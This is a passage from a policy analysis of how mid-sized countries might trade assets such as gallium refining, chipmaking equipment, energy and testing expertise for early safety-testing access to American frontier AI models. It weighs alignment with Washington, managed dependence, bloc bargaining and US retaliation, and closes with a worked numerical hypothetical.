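Leicht thinks this works best for models that any American company can buy. For restricted models, he expects Washington to care more about a partner's security standards and its ties to China. Testing before release is closer to the restricted case, especially when the safeguards are off. So a government that wants to do this testing must offer something useful and also make its institute acceptable to American security officials.

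### What makes an asset valuable

Merchant sets three conditions that an asset must meet to give a country leverage. It must be critical, meaning AI companies could not carry on without it. It must be hard to substitute, so that the United States cannot redesign its technology to avoid needing it. It must also be scarce, with few other suppliers now and no easy way to create more. A country that is not a close US ally, or that avoids committing to either the United States or China, also needs a credible threat to withhold the asset.

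Merchant thinks such a threat would be self-defeating for Australia, whose assets are valuable partly because Washington trusts it to keep supplying them. She calls the alternative "cooperative leverage", in which a country gets good terms because its partner needs and trusts it.

Merchant applies her conditions to Australia's minerals, data centres and testing. The table applies the same conditions to other countries and assets. Its ratings are rough judgements.

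| Asset | Size or position | Critical? | Hard to substitute? | Scarce? | Credible to withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and chips | One company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips | Yes | Yes, for years | Yes | Barely, because stopping sales would hurt the seller |
| Processed minerals | Australia may have 68% of non-Chinese supply of two magnet metals in 2030, and 32% of gallium in 2028–29 | Yes | Yes, for now | Magnet metals yes, gallium not yet | New supply only |
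| Energy and land | A host must compete with building times of 18 to 24 months | Yes | Yes | Only for training sites | Yes, before construction |
| Market | The EU has about 450 million people | For revenue, not for building models | Partly | Only if large | Yes, at a cost to users |
| Testing skill | Ten members in the international testing network | Useful, not essential | Partly | Only for classified work | Hardly, because the tester would lose access |

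The mineral figures come from Merchant and assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. The two magnet metals are neodymium and praseodymium. A second Australian gallium plant could raise the country's share from 32% to 55%, which Merchant considers enough for leverage. Australia would have much less leverage with lithium, because it would supply only about 14% of the non-Chinese total, while Chile and Argentina would supply about 62%.

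### Exchanging each asset for a test

A country that makes chipmaking equipment can bargain over its cooperation with American export policy. The United States wants Dutch help in keeping advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In return for tighter controls, the Netherlands could ask for a written promise that the White House will never ask developers to withhold models from European testers. That promise would be easier to check than a general pledge of friendship, because testers would notice the first time a developer withheld a model.

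South Korea could also offer memory to developers, several of which need it for chips they design themselves. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht suggests giving cooperative developers preferential access to equipment for custom chips. Korean companies could promise a developer early supplies of memory if it gave Korea's institute 20 working days with each new model. The Korean government would probably have to compensate the companies if another buyer offered more.

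Britain has fewer such assets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to young British infrastructure companies, such as Fractile and OLIX, as something Britain could offer the United States. These companies would need to make something American developers depend on before Britain could ask for much in return.

Minerals are more useful in talks between governments. At their October 2025 meeting, Australia and the United States produced a minerals framework and committed to developing a technology deal. Merchant infers that the minerals helped Australia get into the technology negotiations. Getting good terms is harder. Australia could seek a clause letting its institute test each new model at the same time as American agencies, and offer public money for the second gallium plant when both sides sign.

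Electricity and land appeal directly to developers. Leicht's version of the bargain, "compute for access", would give a host's companies the same models as American customers. He thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get that promise. The promise covers only use of the models, so the host would have to ask for testing separately in the siting contract. Testing needs a few chips for a few weeks, far less than guaranteeing service to an entire economy, but Washington would be more likely to object to testing than to use.

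Governments of large markets can bargain with their laws, but even a small government can bargain as a customer. It could buy only models that an approved institute had tested before launch. Citizens could still buy untested models, and each developer could decide whether the contracts were worth the trouble. One country's contracts might be too small to matter to a developer, so several governments could adopt the same purchasing rule and accept each other's tests.

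A testing institute can trade its skill directly for access by offering developers tests they cannot build themselves and warning Washington about threats. General testing skill is no longer scarce. Merchant reports that British companies selling AI assurance earned about £1 billion in 2024. Classified testing is scarcer because Washington shares the necessary secrets with very few countries.

Merchant wants Australia to organise joint tests of adversaries' models by the Five Eyes intelligence partners. Australia could then give Washington its findings on Chinese models in return for access to American ones. This would probably be the easiest exchange to defend in Washington, since both sides would be offering the same kind of help.

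### Aligning closely with one power

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes full alignment as one possible strategy, in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The argument for it depends on the premises that only the superpowers can supply frontier models, that they treat committed partners better than others, and that their guarantees will hold in a crisis.

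The first premise is the safest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, offers some evidence for the second. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* distinguishes the initiative's allies, which help build the technology, from clients, which can buy it on transactional terms. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that Washington can now use models to reward countries that align with it, because it can choose whose access to restore.

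The third premise is doubtful. Chatham House warned in June 2026 that alignment with the United States does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. In July, its *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looked less and less sensible. The export order later in June and the hold on AISI in September both supported the June warning.

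Alignment with Washington brings a real advantage. AISI regained its access within weeks, while most institutes had no access to lose. But that access is a favour, and Washington can withdraw it again.

Aligning with Washington may also limit a country's other partnerships. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, saying that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a testing centre shared by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

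### Managed dependence

Merchant starts from a similar premise, that Australia cannot build frontier models and will depend on the United States whatever it does. But she wants Australia to bargain rather than rely on goodwill, by investing in assets that Washington needs, negotiating written terms with both the US government and the developers, and becoming so useful that cutting it off would be politically damaging. She calls this "managed dependence".

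Shamir and Negele recommend a similar approach for the EU, which they call "strategic indispensability". Because the EU cannot reproduce the whole supply chain, they want data centres on European soil to give it bargaining power over future models and advanced chips.

The weakness in Merchant's plan is that she refuses to use threats. If Australia will supply gallium whatever happens, Washington loses nothing by keeping a model from Australian testers. Merchant answers that trust makes Australia's assets more valuable, because Washington does not have to prepare for Australia to stop supplying them. She cites AUKUS, through which Australia got American defence technology without threatening to close a base.

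AUKUS shows that the United States will share very sensitive technology with a country it trusts, but it is less useful as a precedent for getting a test within a few weeks of a request. Australia could strengthen its position by making new investments, such as the second gallium plant, depend on pre-release access. Withholding new investment would be much less hostile than stopping existing shipments.

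In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June export order, Leicht argues that economic interests do not reliably restrain an administration that acts quickly, for domestic reasons, without considering allies. In that case, an asset would not protect Australia from a sudden ban, but it could still give American companies and officials a reason to seek an exemption afterwards.

### Bargaining as a bloc

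Chatham House prefers that countries negotiate together. It argues that they could then appeal to two interests they share with the big AI companies. One is trust, because the countries are customers, and the other is stability, because nobody benefits from a disaster that spreads across borders. The countries could build on the existing network of safety institutes. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urged Britain to help advance this cooperation.

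In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a bloc of countries that would negotiate jointly for frontier access, using what each contributes to the AI supply chain as leverage. The post cites Judith Dada's list in *The Economist*, which includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Any one of these countries could lose a dispute with Washington on its own, but together they would have more to offer and more ways to resist pressure.

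By guywj's own account, the Netherlands got almost no leverage from ASML and came under more American pressure, even though it may have the strongest position of any middle-sized country. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed up to Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026, during a week in which the Netherlands was lobbying against a bill to let the United States block some ASML sales to China. But the Dutch were defending a company's exports that the US government considered a security risk, so their experience is a poor guide to how it would respond to a request to test a model before release.

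Washington could also divide a bloc by offering one member a better deal. Leicht asks whether Britain would refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls if it had to leave the group to get them. He was discussing a joint project to build a model, but the same offer could break up a group formed only to test models. He proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start.

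The bloc's members would also face unequal risks. The Netherlands and South Korea would risk retaliation against their largest companies, while members without such companies would get the same test results at less risk. A common fund could compensate whichever member Washington targeted, but members would first have to agree on how much each should pay.

guywj replies that nobody has seriously tried to pool this leverage, and that trying would cost little compared with Leicht's $500 billion estimate for a joint frontier project. If the bloc failed, its members would have learned this cheaply. That underestimates the possible cost of retaliation, but a bloc could begin with a modest request, such as joint testing on American servers, before threatening anything.

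### Trading chips for access

The research group Forethought makes the most confrontational proposal. It reasons that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and that those allies supply equipment and chips that American AI companies cannot do without. Forethought argues that the allies should be willing to sell to China instead if Washington refuses them access to its best models and Beijing offers its own. If Washington believed they would do so, it would have a reason to keep sharing. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

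The threat would be very costly to carry out. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that countries with important roles in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal". Brookings advises these countries not to use their supplies as leverage at all, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Washington could also try to block the sales to China under its own export law.

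Forethought can answer that the allies would not need to carry out the threat if Washington believed it. But Washington would have to believe that Japan would arm its most powerful rival to get access to Claude. That would be even harder to believe if Japan only wanted to test the model a few weeks early.

Leicht described a milder bargain to 80,000 Hours, as part of a plan for a joint frontier model. Allies would keep supplying their equipment exclusively to the United States and receive some of the finished chips in return. They could ask for testing on the same terms. The allies would threaten to limit supply only if Washington refused. This is more plausible than openly turning to China, although an ally would still lose sales if it carried out the threat.

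### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht has doubts about the whole effort to influence frontier development from abroad. He made the case in January 2026, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Developers build frontier models in the United States and China, and Washington will not let foreigners dictate how they do it.
2. If a foreign rule becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US government to fight it.
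3. Outside governments have limited influence in Washington, and whatever they spend on this fight they cannot spend on security, trade or access to the models.
4. A safer model benefits the whole world, while the country that demanded it bears the retaliation.

Leicht concludes that these governments should concentrate on adopting AI well and protecting themselves against its misuse. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends negotiating supply agreements with several developers, so that a country has an alternative if one of them raises prices, rations service or cuts it off.

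His argument is stronger against regulation than against testing. Testing leaves developers free to train their models as they choose, and the country that runs the test gets much of the benefit. An institute that finds a way for a model to attack a national payment system can warn the banks, even if the developer changes nothing. AISI's record also shows that outsiders can improve a model's safeguards without coercion.

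Leicht could reply that most governments would protect their banks more cheaply by hiring security engineers than by campaigning for early access. This is probably right for a country without a capable institute. His prediction about burdensome rules is harder to judge. The European Commission is not known to have ordered an evaluation under the AI Act, so nobody can yet say how the US government would respond to one.

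Leicht allows that these countries could influence AI development if they first become stronger. A government could therefore follow his advice by building up its institute and its industrial assets before asking for pre-release tests.

### How the United States could retaliate

Brookings expects that the United States could react even to a carefully presented joint effort. Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Leicht adds that Washington could withhold intelligence or reduce its support for Ukraine. A government therefore has to consider its whole relationship with the United States, even if its request concerns only one model.

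The United States already objects to foreign technology rules. According to Chatham House, the US Embassy in London warned that a British ban would burden American firms, echoing an executive order against what President Trump calls "overseas extortion" of American technology companies.

However, retaliation does not always spread to model testing. AISI kept testing American models after Washington suspended its technology agreement with Britain. Washington also has less reason to resent a request for a short test than a tax or a ban, especially if the tester has no power to delay the launch.

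### Whether leverage shrinks as models improve

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest. That country's lead would keep growing, and it would need less and less from other countries. Forethought also expects outside governments to have less leverage the longer they wait.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) are more optimistic about physical assets. They describe four possible futures, depending on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. In the one they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast, the gap is large, and Washington restricts access to the best US models. They think a position in the supply chain would be most valuable in that future, because it might be a country's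 only way to keep its access.

These views could each be right about a different period. Even a very capable AI needs chips, metals and electricity, and new mines and factories would take time to build. Until they are built, a supplier could have more leverage than it has today, but afterwards it might have almost none.

Using this leverage could also weaken it over time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that supply restrictions cause immediate damage but encourage buyers to stockpile, find substitutes and build their own industries. A government that cut off gallium exports once might get the pre-release test it wanted, but buyers might no longer need its gallium a few years later.

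Of the assets a government can bargain with, testing skill loses value fastest. GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. An institute that stops building harder tests will soon have little to offer developers, whereas a refinery can stay useful for years. A government with both could use the refinery to get a long agreement and the institute to give developers a reason to renew it.

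### One ally alone, then with four partners

A hypothetical ally has a skilled testing institute that specialises in attacks on power grids, and a refinery that could produce a third of the gallium made outside China. Chinese competition keeps prices so low that the refinery needs a subsidy of $15 million a year. The ally's government values early tests of American models at $20 million a year. All these figures are invented.

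The ally first negotiates alone, offering a developer power-grid tests that the developer could not design itself. The developer is interested but busy with its launch, so it offers five days of access instead of the 20 the ally wants. The offer also depends on Washington's agreement.

The ally then offers Washington a guaranteed supply of gallium. If the ally plans to subsidise the refinery anyway, Washington has no reason to give anything in return. The ally therefore says it will pay the subsidy only if its institute can test the models. Washington can believe this because closing the refinery would save the ally $15 million a year. A threat to stop a profitable export would be less believable, since the ally would lose money by carrying it out.

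Washington can now get the gallium in two ways. It can pay the $15 million itself, or it can allow the tests and accept some risk of leaks and delays. If American officials put the cost of that risk at $10 million a year, allowing the tests is cheaper. The ally gets tests worth $20 million for a $15 million subsidy, so both sides gain. If the officials put the cost at $25 million, Washington will pay the subsidy and refuse the tests. The ally can lower the officials' estimate by vetting its staff and testing on the developer's servers.

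Next, the ally brings in four partners: a maker of chip equipment, a maker of memory chips, a country with spare hydropower and a country with a large market. Suppose each of the five offers new support that would cost Washington $15 million a year to buy, or $75 million in total. In return, the group asks for a single joint testing team. Officials put the cost of that team at $30 million, because it involves more people than one institute but only one site. Even at double that estimate, allowing the tests would be cheaper than buying the support. The developer is also more willing to offer 20 days, because it faces one set of tests instead of five and wants to sell in the large market.

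Washington might still try to split the group. It could offer the first ally tests of its own and also pay for the refinery, raising the ally's gain from $5 million a year to $20 million. To discourage this, each member could pay the joint centre a $50 million deposit, which it would lose if it left. The ally would then need more than three years of the better deal to recover the deposit. An American offer that included a security guarantee might still persuade it to leave.

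The group would also have to decide what to tell a sixth country that had contributed nothing. If the centre shared everything, each member would have a reason to let the others pay. But if it withheld even urgent warnings, attackers could break into the sixth country's power grid and perhaps reach the members' networks from there. The centre could send those warnings to everyone but let only contributors choose the test questions and read the full results.
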